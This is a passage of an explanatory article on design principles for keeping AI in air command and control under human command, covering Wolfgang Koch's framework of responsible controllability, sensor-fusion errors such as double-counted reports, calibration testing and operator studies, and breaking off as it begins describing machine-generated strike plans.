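# Keeping AI in Air Command and Control Under Human Command: Design Principles

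## Air command and control, and what it means to control AI in it

Air command and control (air C2) is the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs air operations and air defence. It includes radar sites and the software that combines their data, the officers who watch the displays, the headquarters that plans each day's flying, and the links that carry orders to pilots and missile crews. Air forces have automated parts of this work since the 1950s, when the first computers began to track radar contacts. AI widens the range of tasks that software can do, which now includes interpreting sensor data, proposing plans and, in test aircraft, flying. The commander is still responsible for the result. The engineering problem is to build systems that the commander understands, can direct and stop, and can honestly take responsibility for.

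### From radar contact to assessment

Suppose that, during a conflict, a long-range radar detects an aircraft with no flight plan heading for allied territory. The air commander has already settled much of the response. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) places air power under a single officer, in most operations the Combined Force Air Component Commander, who normally also serves as air and missile defence commander. In that second role, the officer sets the weapons control procedures, which determine when crews may fire. Many forces use three settings: "weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "weapons tight" only at targets that crews have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how troops may use force in an operation, add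 further limits. The headquarters has also chosen a course of action (a plan for which forces do what, when and by which route) and turned it into an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours. As a result, fighters are already on patrol when the aircraft appears.

The radar return goes first to a sensor fusion post, which combines data from several sensors and sources into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. Staff at a second post correlate the local tracks with outside data and publish the "recognised air picture". This is the airborne part of what soldiers call the situation picture, a combined display of what they believe is where.

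The battle manager, an officer at a console in the air control centre, follows this picture and assigns aircraft or weapons to tasks. The battle manager decides whether the patrolling fighters or a surface-to-air missile battery should deal with the unknown aircraft. If the fighters are chosen, a controller guides them towards it. The crew of an airborne early warning aircraft can do the same job from the air.

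One level up, in the air component's headquarters, the combat operations division oversees the day's tasking order. Its officers can add a sortie, delete one or redirect aircraft in flight, so they decide whether to divert the nearest fighters if those belong to another mission. The division also makes any decision that the commander has not delegated further, which may include permission to engage. A legal adviser belongs to the command group, and each nation that has handed over forces keeps a representative there, the "red card holder", who can veto a task that national restrictions forbid.

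The pilot has to find the same aircraft with the fighter's own sensors, check that it fits the controller's description, and decide whether to release a weapon. Even when ordered to engage, a pilot who sees an airliner where the controller announced a bomber has to hold fire. Afterwards the pilot's report goes through the squadron and wing back to the air control centre and the headquarters, where an assessment branch judges whether the action served its purpose. That judgement can take days or weeks, and the planners use it in later tasking orders. The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, deciding on, engaging and assessing a target.

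In peacetime the same contact would usually end with an interception and an escort. NATO continuously monitors air traffic in and around Europe for this purpose, and its air operations centres at Uedem in Germany and Torrejón in Spain run the standing air policing missions.

NATO calls the arrangement centralised control and decentralised execution. It is needed because no single person can follow every simultaneous operation, and subordinates must be able to act when data links fail. Several people, including the pilot, therefore shared authority over the use of force long before AI arrived. Saying that "a human decides" means little without specifying which human, with what information and in how much time.

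### Where AI sits in late 2026

AI has advanced furthest at the data end of this chain. The US military's Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). NATO has its own Task Force Maven, led by a colonel who works for the alliance's supreme commander in Europe (Forces News, *Melting the frozen middle*).

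Public evidence about AI at the battle manager's console comes mostly from experiments. The US Air Force runs a series named DASH, in which battle managers work alongside AI software. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, said the AI systems supplied thousands of solutions to the problems in the exercise. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that a further round had followed by September. The number of solutions is ambiguous evidence, because a battle manager with thousands of options has a harder choice than one with three, unless the software also ranks them and gives reasons that a person can check in the time available.

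AI for the cockpit is at the flight-test stage. In July 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) described aircraft that the US Air Force has modified so that AI agents can fly them. Technical success would not be enough to decide whether the agents are used. In September, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. Of these, permissions are the most closely tied to command, because someone has to decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

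NATO's policy allows weapon systems with AI to operate in automatic modes, provided that there is "appropriate human-machine interaction" and that clear human responsibility ensures accountability. The word "appropriate" leaves engineers to work out what the person needs to see, and when.

### The Future Combat Air System

The most developed European attempt to work this out grew up around the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). French president Emmanuel Macron and German chancellor Angela Merkel launched the programme in 2017 to replace France's Rafale jets and the German and Spanish Eurofighters. The programme centred on a crewed fighter, and unmanned aircraft called remote carriers were to fly with it, protect its pilot and take on reconnaissance and combat tasks. A network called the "combat cloud" was to connect them all. It would distribute, check and fuse data and use the result to manage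 sensors, aircraft, communication links and weapons. The planners also wanted to connect upgraded versions of existing aircraft, according to Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute.

In June 2026, Macron and the present German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to scrap the joint fighter project, which would have cost about €100 billion (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and France's Dassault Aviation had fought for months over specifications and control. The French and German governments also wanted different aircraft. Merz saw no need for Germany to have a nuclear-capable jet that could land on an aircraft carrier.

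The combat cloud has survived, at least as an intention. A German official told AFP, in *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, that the "actual core of FCAS", the "nervous system" that connects aircraft and drones, would continue as a European system. The remaining parts may keep the FCAS name, a compromise that Rinke considered mainly symbolic. In October the head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, announced a national fighter that should fly conventional missions by 2040, but told parliament that France must "absolutely continue" work on the cloud with Germany and others. He and his German counterpart want common operational requirements for it, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*.

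Germany has yet to choose a successor. On 7 November, dpa-AFX (2026), in *Pistorius*, reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027 between joining the British, Italian and Japanese Global Combat Air Programme and pursuing an Airbus-led project with other European partners for the early 2040s. Ten days later, Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, still described the outcome as open. Funding is a more immediate problem. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, reported that the existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026 and that German and Spanish companies have urged continued government spending on a sixth-generation aircraft.

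For command and control, losing the airframe matters less than what happens to the cloud, because the cloud is where AI would fuse data and pass on orders. The design principles for such a network depend on the partners, not on which fighter connects to it. If Germany joins the Global Combat Air Programme, its engineers will have to argue for principles that the other members did not help draft.

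### Koch's framework

Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, has worked out those principles in the most detail. His *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (2022) begins with two human faculties, the mind that perceives and the will that acts, and he assigns a type of machine to each. Cognitive machines help people perceive and understand a situation, and volitive machines turn people's decisions into automatically executed commands. In the air-defence example, the software that builds the air picture is cognitive, while software that turned the battle manager's decision to intercept into commands for sensors, data links and aircraft would be volitive.

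In Koch's view, only persons perceive or decide in the proper sense. He considers "artificial instinct", a phrase of the novelist Stanisław Lem, perhaps a better name than "AI". He uses "AI" to cover model-based methods such as Bayesian estimation and game theory as well as machine learning, so a conventional tracking algorithm falls under the same principles as a neural network.

Both types of machine can fail in ways that their users do not notice. Koch lists corrupted data, including "data incest", in which a system counts the same information twice as if it came from independent sources. Algorithms can show objects that do not exist or miss objects that do. An enemy can take over a sensor and feed in deceptive data. People also introduce errors, such as through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Koch wants systems to detect and compensate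 for such faults, a capacity he calls "artificial self-criticism".

Two kinds of assistance are meant to keep the user critical as well. Reflective assistance helps a person question and check what the machine proposes. An operator might enlarge the image of a suspected target, or ask which sensor tipped the classification towards "hostile" and how confident the system was. Stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Normative assistance checks proposed actions against law and rules of engagement. Koch ties both to definitions of "truth" as agreement between a person's awareness and the actual situation, and "goodness" as agreement between the person's choices and the norms. An engagement can fail on either count, since a crew may follow every rule while firing at the wrong aircraft, or identify the aircraft correctly and attack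 it unlawfully.

From this Koch derives what he calls responsible controllability, the property that a human can understand, direct and stop the system well enough to answer for its use. He divides it into three engineering tasks:

1. Design the automation so that people can master each situation mentally and emotionally.
2. Identify technical design principles that make responsible use easier.
3. Make sure that the people in charge always keep "full superiority" in what they know, in what they decide and in which actions remain open to them.

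*AI for Aerospace and Electronic Systems*, a lecture abstract from the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society, repeats the tasks almost word for word and applies them to aerospace systems generally.

The first task is easier to test than the second. Experimenters can measure whether an operator under stress still catches a false identification, so evidence could refute claims about the first task. The second task describes a research programme, which has to be judged by what it produces. The first task is also unusual because it includes the word "emotionally", which means that designers as well as trainers must deal with fear, haste and misplaced trust. Koch's group proposed a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, partly to let soldiers experience that stress.

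The third is the hardest to take literally, because a fusion system processes far more data than any officer could inspect, so a human cannot have more information than the machine. A workable reading comes from Koch's own requirement that operators be able to query all technical information relevant to justifying a target. On that reading, the human has superiority if they can access everything in the system that bears on the decision, if no command exceeds what they have authorised, and if they can still choose alternatives to the machine's proposal. Even then, the right to query is useful only to the extent that operators have time to use it.

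### A panel and a leadership philosophy

Koch developed these ideas with others. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE founded an expert panel on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS. The panel began in Germany in 2019 and aimed to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" while the system's design was still open. Its motto was "ethical and legal compliance by design". The German defence and foreign ministries took part, as did universities, foundations and think tanks.

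The founders describe the panel as independent, and its members are unpaid. The FCAS Forum website, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists sixteen members, including a novelist, a theologian and several security researchers. Three work for Airbus, including the company's head of FCAS and its chief architect for the system, and a fourth is Koch himself. This membership brought ethical questions directly to the people who would design the architecture, but it also means that the panel could not serve as an outside check on them.

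The older root is Innere Führung (roughly "inner leadership"), the leadership philosophy that West Germany adopted in the 1950s for its new armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Its founders had seen how the Nazi dictatorship used military obedience, so they wanted a "citizen in uniform" who keeps a citizen's rights and conscience and obeys out of understanding. German law accordingly forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

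Koch quotes Wolf von Baudissin, the officer most closely associated with this philosophy, more than any other author. Baudissin argued that the more destructive weapons become, the more the "people behind the weapons" must know what they are doing, and he warned against the soldier who becomes "a mere functionary of violence". But in 1957 he welcomed automation because it would free people for work that suits human beings, and Koch gives the same reason for taking routine and mass tasks away from commanders. The other half of the framework comes from the Bundeswehr's basic concept of 2018, which names the personal responsibility of decision-makers and the implementation of their will in every situation as the two marks of military leadership. A volitive machine helps implement the decision-makers' will, but it could do so at the expense of their personal responsibility.

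These origins explain why Koch asks for more than reliable equipment. If soldiers have a duty to judge a superior's orders, they should have at least as strong a duty to judge a computer's recommendations. The origins also limit how widely the framework applies, because its view of the person rests on free will, conscience and, in places, Christian ethics. Other armed forces may accept the engineering tasks without accepting those foundations.

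### Loops, control and responsibility

Discussion of AI weapons usually uses simpler terms. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular action. A human is *on the loop* if the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. For example, a missile battery's operator is in the loop when the battery proposes a launch and waits for consent, but on the loop when the same battery is switched to a mode in which it fires unless the operator stops it.

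Both terms describe where a person stands in a process. Meaningful human control is a standard for what the person does there, and it requires human involvement in the use of force to be informed and effective. An operator who has three seconds to approve a target and no means of checking it is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A commander who understands how an automatic missile defence behaves, confines it to one area and one hour, and can switch it off may have a better claim to control, although nobody approves the individual shots.

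Koch wants meaningful human control to be understood more broadly than the loop terms suggest, and regards "accountable responsibility" as the more fundamental notion, partly because people have less and less time to take part in weapons decisions. He holds that fully automated weapons on unmanned aircraft may be justifiable, even necessary, in some situations. A rule that requires approval of every shot would either forbid those uses or lead people to approve by reflex. The design must instead guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

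The loop terms also direct attention to the last seconds before a weapon is released, whereas people shape the outcome much earlier. Koch locates responsibility in research, development, certification and mission preparation as well as in combat. At each level he asks who bears it, for whom, and to which authority that person must justify what was done. The last question comes from the origin of the word, because to be responsible is to have to respond, as a defendant does to a judge. *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, from Fraunhofer's successor research programme, likewise states that responsibility "goes beyond concepts such as 'human-in-the-loop'".

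When the panel began, Reimund Neugebauer, the president of the Fraunhofer society, spoke of "full human control" of FCAS "at all times and under all circumstances". Koch's formula of accountable responsibility is weaker, since it permits engagements in which no human acts at the decisive moment. On its own it would be easy to satisfy, because a headquarters could write an officer's name beside every automated function and change nothing else. Koch rules out that reading by calling the military use of technically uncontrollable technology immoral in itself, and by treating legal liability alone as insufficient. Accountable responsibility therefore depends on control, meaning that the named officer must have been able to know what the system would do and to prevent it.

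A harder problem with the formula is that Koch wants one distinct person to answer for a mistake, yet spreads responsibility over everyone from the programmer to the pilot. If the fusion software in the air-defence example had labelled an airliner a bomber, the engineer who chose the training data, the official who certified the software, the commander who set "weapons free" and the battle manager who trusted the label would each have contributed to the mistake. An organisation can decide in advance which of them will answer for it, but whether that person could fairly do so depends on what the system allowed each of them to see and stop.

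## Building a situation picture that shows its own errors

A battle manager can catch a wrong "hostile" label only if the display gives some sign of how the software arrived at it. An air picture can easily hide this, because the same symbol can stand for an aircraft that three radars have followed for ten minutes or for a guess from one faint echo. Koch treats this as a moral problem as much as a technical one. In an earlier paper, *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, he argues that people cannot act responsibly unless they reliably know the limits of their knowledge. The display must therefore make remaining inaccuracies, ambiguities and open questions easy to grasp, which requires the software to keep track of its uncertainty from the first radar echo onwards.

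### From detection to display

Fusion software works in five steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. In the first step, detection, a radar receives echoes from aircraft, birds, rain and waves, and its software reports a detection whenever an echo exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold picks up aircraft with fainter echoes but also lets through more false detections.

The software then matches each detection to a track. It predicts where every tracked object should be and looks for the detection that fits best, measuring distance relative to the track's uncertainty. A detection two kilometres from the predicted position fits a track with an uncertainty of three kilometres, but not one with an uncertainty of a hundred metres. When two aircraft cross, the software can swap their tracks and may label an airliner as a bomber. Detections that fit no track may belong to a new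 object. Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for an open-source tracking library, uses a tracker that waits for five detections before it starts a track. This rule prevents many false tracks but delays the appearance of real aircraft.

Most trackers estimate movement with a Kalman filter or a variant of it, which combines a prediction with a measurement, weighting each according to its uncertainty. Suppose the software predicts that the unknown aircraft is 100 km away, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 km), and the radar measures 103 km, with a variance of 1. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which moves the estimate to 102.4 km and lowers its variance to 0.8. Every track therefore includes an estimate of its own likely error. The calculation is valid only if the error in the new measurement is independent of the errors already in the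 track.

Classification adds an identity, using evidence such as flight plans, speed and height, camera images, radio emissions, and replies to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft's transponder. In the last step, the display reduces all of this to a symbol, a colour and a line of text. Koch distinguishes the picture's "logical truth", its agreement with the actual situation, from its "ergonomic truth", its fit with the user's tasks and abilities. A screen that showed the full error statistics of 1,000 tracks might have high logical truth, but no battle manager could use it.

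### What a "hostile" flag is worth

In an illustrative air picture of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile. A classifier flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 3% of the harmless ones, so on average it flags 19 hostile tracks and 29.4 harmless ones. A flagged track therefore has a 39% chance of being hostile (19 / 48.4). The chance is this low because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 49 to 1, so even a 3% error rate among them produces more flags than the hostile tracks do.

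Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is convenient for fusion, because each new report needs only one multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the report if the track is hostile, divided by the chance of that report if the track is harmless. Here it is 0.95 / 0.03 = 31.7. Before the report, the odds that the track is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and multiplying by 31.7 gives 0.65 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability that the track is hostile, which is 0.65 / 1.65 = 39%.

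A flag that raises the probability from 2% to 39% is useful because it justifies pointing another sensor at the aircraft or sending fighters to look. The rules of engagement should determine how high the probability must be before anyone may use force. The probability after a flag depends heavily on the starting odds. If 200 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as in a mass attack, the same flag would raise the probability to 89%, and if only 2 were hostile, it would raise it to 6%. Somebody has to set those starting odds by judging the state of the conflict, which no sensor can do.

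### The same report counted twice

Suppose the radar site that produced the flag sends it both to the national fusion post and to an allied centre, which forwards it to the fusion post under its own track number. If the fusion post treats the forwarded copy as new evidence, its software multiplies the odds by 31.7 again. The odds become 20.5 to 1, and the display shows 95%. But the copy adds no information about the aircraft, and 39% of the tracks that reach the screen this way are hostile.

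| Evidence at the fusion post | Odds computed | Probability displayed | Share actually hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.02 to 1 | 2% | 2% |
| One flag | 0.65 to 1 | 39% | 39% |
| The same flag, counted twice | 20.5 to 1 | 95% | 39% |
| Flags from two independent classifiers | 20.5 to 1 | 95% | 95% |

Koch lists this vulnerability as "data incest." It is hard to catch because the bottom two rows look identical on the screen, so even a careful officer who asks whether a second source agrees will be told that one does.

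Position estimates have the same problem. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a minimal example with two estimates of one quantity, each with a variance of 1. If the estimates are independent, combining them halves the variance to 0.5. If both share the same error, combining them adds no information, so a variance of 0.5 is unjustified.

The Stone Soup tutorial reproduces the effect in a small network. Two simulated sensors observe three moving targets for 60 seconds. One sensor reports both directly to the top fusion node and to a lower node, which passes its own fused tracks upwards. The tracks at the top node show less uncertainty than in a second run without the sensor's link to the lower node, which could be mistaken for better performance. The tutorial compares only the reported uncertainty of the two networks, not their actual errors, so the diagnosis of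 overconfidence depends on knowing that a duplicate path exists. An operator of a real network would seldom have a version without the duplicate path for comparison.

Removing the link solves the problem, but the lower node then no longer receives data from that sensor, and the top node loses the sensor entirely if the direct connection fails. Designers of a combat cloud want several routes so that it can survive such losses. They can keep the routes if every detection carries an identifier that lets the receiver discard duplicates, but the identifiers are lost when a node forwards a finished track without the detections used to build it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that nodes exchange innovations where possible. An innovation is the difference between what a sensor measured and what the filter predicted, and innovations from different nodes are closer to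 independent than complete estimates are.

When nobody knows how far two estimates depend on each other, engineers can use covariance intersection. This method takes a weighted average of the inverse variances instead of adding them:

1 / fused variance = ω / variance A + (1 − ω) / variance B, with ω between 0 and 1

When two estimates each have a variance of 1, the combined variance is 1 whatever the weight. This is correct if the estimates are copies, but too cautious if they are independent. The same approach would leave the flagged aircraft's probability at 39% until the second report is shown to have a separate origin. In air defence, that caution causes delay because a real attacker stays at 39% for longer.

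### Artefacts, blind spots and captured sensors

Koch's list also includes artefacts, blind spots and corrupted data. An artefact is a false object, such as a second track for one aircraft when two radars are slightly misaligned. Blind spots are harder to notice, because an empty patch of screen looks the same whether the sky there is clear or nobody is observing it. A hill may hide low-flying aircraft, or a classifier may fail on a type of drone that was missing from its training images. Corrupted data, which in Koch's phrase turns "data fusion into confusion", can come from a wrong clock, a programming error or mislabelled training examples.

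An enemy can also deceive a sensor without capturing it, by manipulating the signals it receives. Koch cites a well-known experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a panda, invisible to people, led a trained neural network to classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. He adds that many military applications lack enough representative training data, and concludes that model-based algorithms should "enclose" data-driven ones. For example, an explicit model of flight could reject the label "helicopter" for an object moving at 900 km/h, however confident the image classifier was.

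Several of these faults occurred together in a friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea in December 2024, which involved no AI. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigators found that the ship's IFF had repeatedly shown stale data and failed to match its replies to the shared radar tracks. The ship's own radar coverage was reduced while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the datalink on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had failed for about three hours that evening. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft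 had landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown", and the ship's team mistook the first for an anti-ship missile.

The officers on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. Bayes' rule shows how much that belief matters. Suppose a working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and none from hostile ones. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If the equipment fails half the time, silence is only about twice as likely from a hostile aircraft, which makes it weak evidence. An officer cannot tell these cases apart if the display shows "no reply" without the condition of the equipment.

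Equipment was only part of the cause. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention equipment and attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The investigators blamed the captain most, because the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they also cited over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's systems. A better display would not have made up for the lack of joint training, but it could have corrected the false belief about IFF. The Navy later found the IFF fault across its surface fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system. Such errors still happen. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went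 down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) cites a preliminary assessment that a US F-16 pilot had to eject on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

### What artificial self-criticism requires

Koch does not specify how artificial self-criticism should work, but the fusion literature has methods for it, starting with provenance. Each track needs a record of which sensors contributed to it, when, and by which route. This record lets software find duplicate reports and lets an operator remove a suspect sensor's contribution. The University of Skövde's *WP4*, a research project on airborne threats, set out to make uncertainty traceable through the whole fusion process so that users could see how the system combines it.

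Age stamps have to give the time a position was measured, not the time the data arrived. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in a minute, so it could be anywhere within 15 km of a minute-old position. The software should increase a track's uncertainty as its last measurement ages, and the display should show that growth, because a sharp symbol at the last known position is misleading.

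Consistency checks compare the errors that a filter predicts with those that occur. For a single quantity, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is the square of the difference between measurement and prediction, divided by the variance that the filter calculates for that difference. It should average about 1. If it averages about 2 over a long run, the true variance is about twice the calculated one, as might happen after double counting. Software can compute NIS during operations because the calculation does not require the aircraft's true position. A stricter version, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), compares the estimate with the truth, so it works only in simulations or trials with instrumented aircraft. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers to treat persistent deviations in either figure as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or source of noise.

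Data from one source can also expose errors in another. Airliners broadcast their positions, so a radar that places all of them two kilometres too far north is probably misaligned. Friendly aircraft in known positions provide a similar test for IFF, since repeated failures to reply indicate faulty equipment. Such a test might have alerted the Gettysburg's watch.

A classifier needs a way to report that an input resembles nothing in its training data. If its only options are "airliner", "fighter" and "bomber", it will label a balloon as one of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Acoustic-Based Drone Detection and Localization under Adverse Noise Conditions* (Çayli, Xiao and Wang, 2026) applies uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to acoustic drone detection. Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. *Human Autonomy Teaming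 and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of a decision aid of this kind, which estimates its own reliability from the features of each situation.

### Measuring calibration

To check whether about 70% of the tracks that a system marks "70%" really are hostile, testers need a set of tracks whose true identity they know. They sort the tracks into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that was actually hostile. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

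ECE = sum over all bins of (tracks in the bin / all tracks) × |share hostile − average confidence|

A low ECE can mislead, as the double-counting example shows. The 48 flagged tracks are rated 95% likely to be hostile, but only 39% are, a gap of 56 percentage points. The other 952 tracks, nearly all harmless, are rated close to zero, which is about right. The ECE weights each bin by its size, so it comes to less than 3 percentage points, which looks excellent even though the system is badly wrong about the aircraft a commander might engage. Testers should therefore report calibration separately for flagged tracks, and also for each sensor, region and type of weather. Dividing the data this way soon leaves few tracks in each bin. With only 48 tracks, chance alone shifts the observed share of hostile ones by about 7 points either way, so a serious test needs many more hostile examples than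 routine flying provides.

Test ranges supply those examples artificially, so the proportion of hostile tracks may differ from that in a real operation. If half the tracks in a trial are hostile, a track flagged by the same classifier has a 97% chance of being hostile. Software that uses this figure in an operation where only 20 in 1,000 tracks are hostile will overstate that chance by 58 percentage points, even without duplicate reports. Engineers can correct for the difference with the odds formula if they know the new proportion, but in war they can only estimate it.

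A system can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If it assigned 2% to every track in the example, it would be right about the overall rate of hostile aircraft but would never single one out. Buyers need to specify both calibration and the ability to separate hostile from harmless tracks.

### What operators do with displayed uncertainty

Once the numbers are honest, it would seem obvious to show them. Experiments give this idea only limited support. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles in each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a note stated whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. The note had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did react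 to it. When confidence was low they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice, and they took longer and reported a higher workload. (More information about the software's reasoning did improve accuracy, which bears on how people check single recommendations.)

Professionals have behaved similarly. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise an older study of pilots deciding how to respond to icing. A continuously updated confidence display reduced automation bias, but pilots commonly reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. An air-defence operator with the same habit would dismiss a correct warning about an attacker whenever the radar data were poor, as they often are during enemy jamming.

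People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 participants to judge from stated confidence alone whether an AI had correctly identified the more numerous colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could not check for themselves, and the experimenters set the AI to be right half the time. Each person made 50 judgements with immediate feedback. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten. The final accuracy was about the same with a neutrally calibrated AI (62% to 86%). When the experimenters reversed the scale, so that high confidence indicated a wrong answer, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to adapt.

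Air defence operators get too little timely feedback to learn how far to trust a miscalibrated AI. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might accept some miscalibration, and concentrate on supporting the collaboration, if people can recalibrate the AI mentally. Operators seldom learn within seconds whether an identification was right, after an interception they may learn it days later or never, and they cannot make fifty mistakes while they learn to adjust. Good enemy decoys also produce the reversed scale, making the system most confident where it is wrong. Training with recorded or simulated tracks can provide the missing feedback, but only for errors the trainers thought to include.

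Adding an "uncertain" category can still leave threats unflagged. Schulze and colleagues tested 35 people, mostly students, without AI support to obtain a baseline for their planned decision aid. In 12-minute scenarios, participants sorted 30 vessels into friendly, uncertain and suspect by counting warning signs. They rarely confused friendly with suspect vessels, but they failed to label 25% to 40% of the suspect vessels as suspect, mostly choosing "uncertain" instead. Threats could go unnoticed in a similar category on a fusion display unless the category triggers an action, such as a request for another sensor reading.

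How a display draws uncertainty also affects decisions. In *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), a pilot experiment on path planning, displaying a moderate level of variance reduced ambiguity and improved performance. In a review, DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, noted that most work on such graphics examined whether they were technically feasible and seldom whether they helped users. Because DST Group also noted that experienced and inexperienced users performed very differently, results from students are weak evidence of how battle managers would perform.

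Doroftei and colleagues' *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends showing how old and how uncertain the data are, giving access to the underlying sensor view with a single action, and collecting the relevant evidence for a track in one compact place. These recommendations are not experimental results, but they fit the experiments better than a bare percentage does. An operator who sees "62%" can only adjust how much to trust the aircraft's label, while one who sees "Radar only, 40 seconds old, IFF faulty" knows what to check next.

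### When the checks share the error

All these methods look for disagreement, so they fail when every source makes the same mistake. For example, a second classifier at another site, with its own camera, might also flag the track that stood at 39%. Engineers trained both classifiers on the same images. Each wrongly flags 3% of harmless tracks, but the second also flags half of the harmless tracks that the first wrongly flags. The second flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability to 55%. Software that treats the two flags as independent would display 95%. A provenance record would not expose the error by listing the sensors, because the reports do come from different ones. The record would also have to include the training data, which suppliers may not disclose.

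Tests of a single sensor have a similar weakness. A radar with a constant offset of five kilometres still agrees with predictions based on its own earlier measurements, so its NIS looks normal. A second radar would reveal the offset, unless both take their position or time from a satellite-navigation signal that an enemy has falsified. Covariance intersection does not solve this, because it protects against unknown dependence between two estimates but assumes that the stated uncertainty of each is accurate. Blind spots produce no data to test, and a decoy that closely imitates a familiar aircraft will pass a check for unfamiliar inputs. The best protection is evidence from a source that works by a different physical principle, such as a pilot's view of an aircraft that radar has labelled, together with a separately computed map of what each sensor can currently observe.

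Even the pilot or operator may not be an independent source. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in their own judgement drifted towards the AI's stated confidence over 120 decisions, and that the effect continued when they worked alone afterwards. Real-time feedback weakened the effect. If an operator confirms a "hostile" label after seeing it, and the confirmation enters the network as a separate human report, the software may count its own output twice. The provenance record should therefore show whether a person formed a judgement before or after seeing the machine's.

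## Machine-generated plans and what commanders can do with them

A battle manager who knows how far to trust the air picture still has to decide what to do about the unknown aircraft. The patrolling fighters could intercept it, a missile battery could engage it, or a reconnaissance aircraft could take a closer look, and each choice ties up fuel, data links and crews that other missions may need. Planning software can now propose plans within seconds. People still approve the plan, but the software determines which plans they see and in what order, so approving gives them only part of the control.

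### From intent to a ranked list

A planning tool takes in the commander's intent (what the operation should achieve and what may be sacrificed for it), the limits no plan may break, and the forces available. It generates candidate courses of action, discards the infeasible ones, scores the rest and shows one or more of the best. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes CONCORD, a research system for air strikes that makes these steps unusually easy to inspect.

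A CONCORD plan combines six choices: the timing of an attack on the enemy's air defences, the corridor for the aircraft making this attack, the corridor for the strike aircraft, the range at which to release weapons, the use of decoys, and the maximum share of air-defence sites that can still be standing for the strike to go ahead. There are 8,640 possible plans. A program trained on 8,000 simulated missions picks one based on a description of the situation.

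The commander's intent enters as a set of weights:

score = 0.40 × share of target value destroyed + 0.35 × share of crewed aircraft that survive + smaller terms for fuel, timing, exposure and lost expendable aircraft

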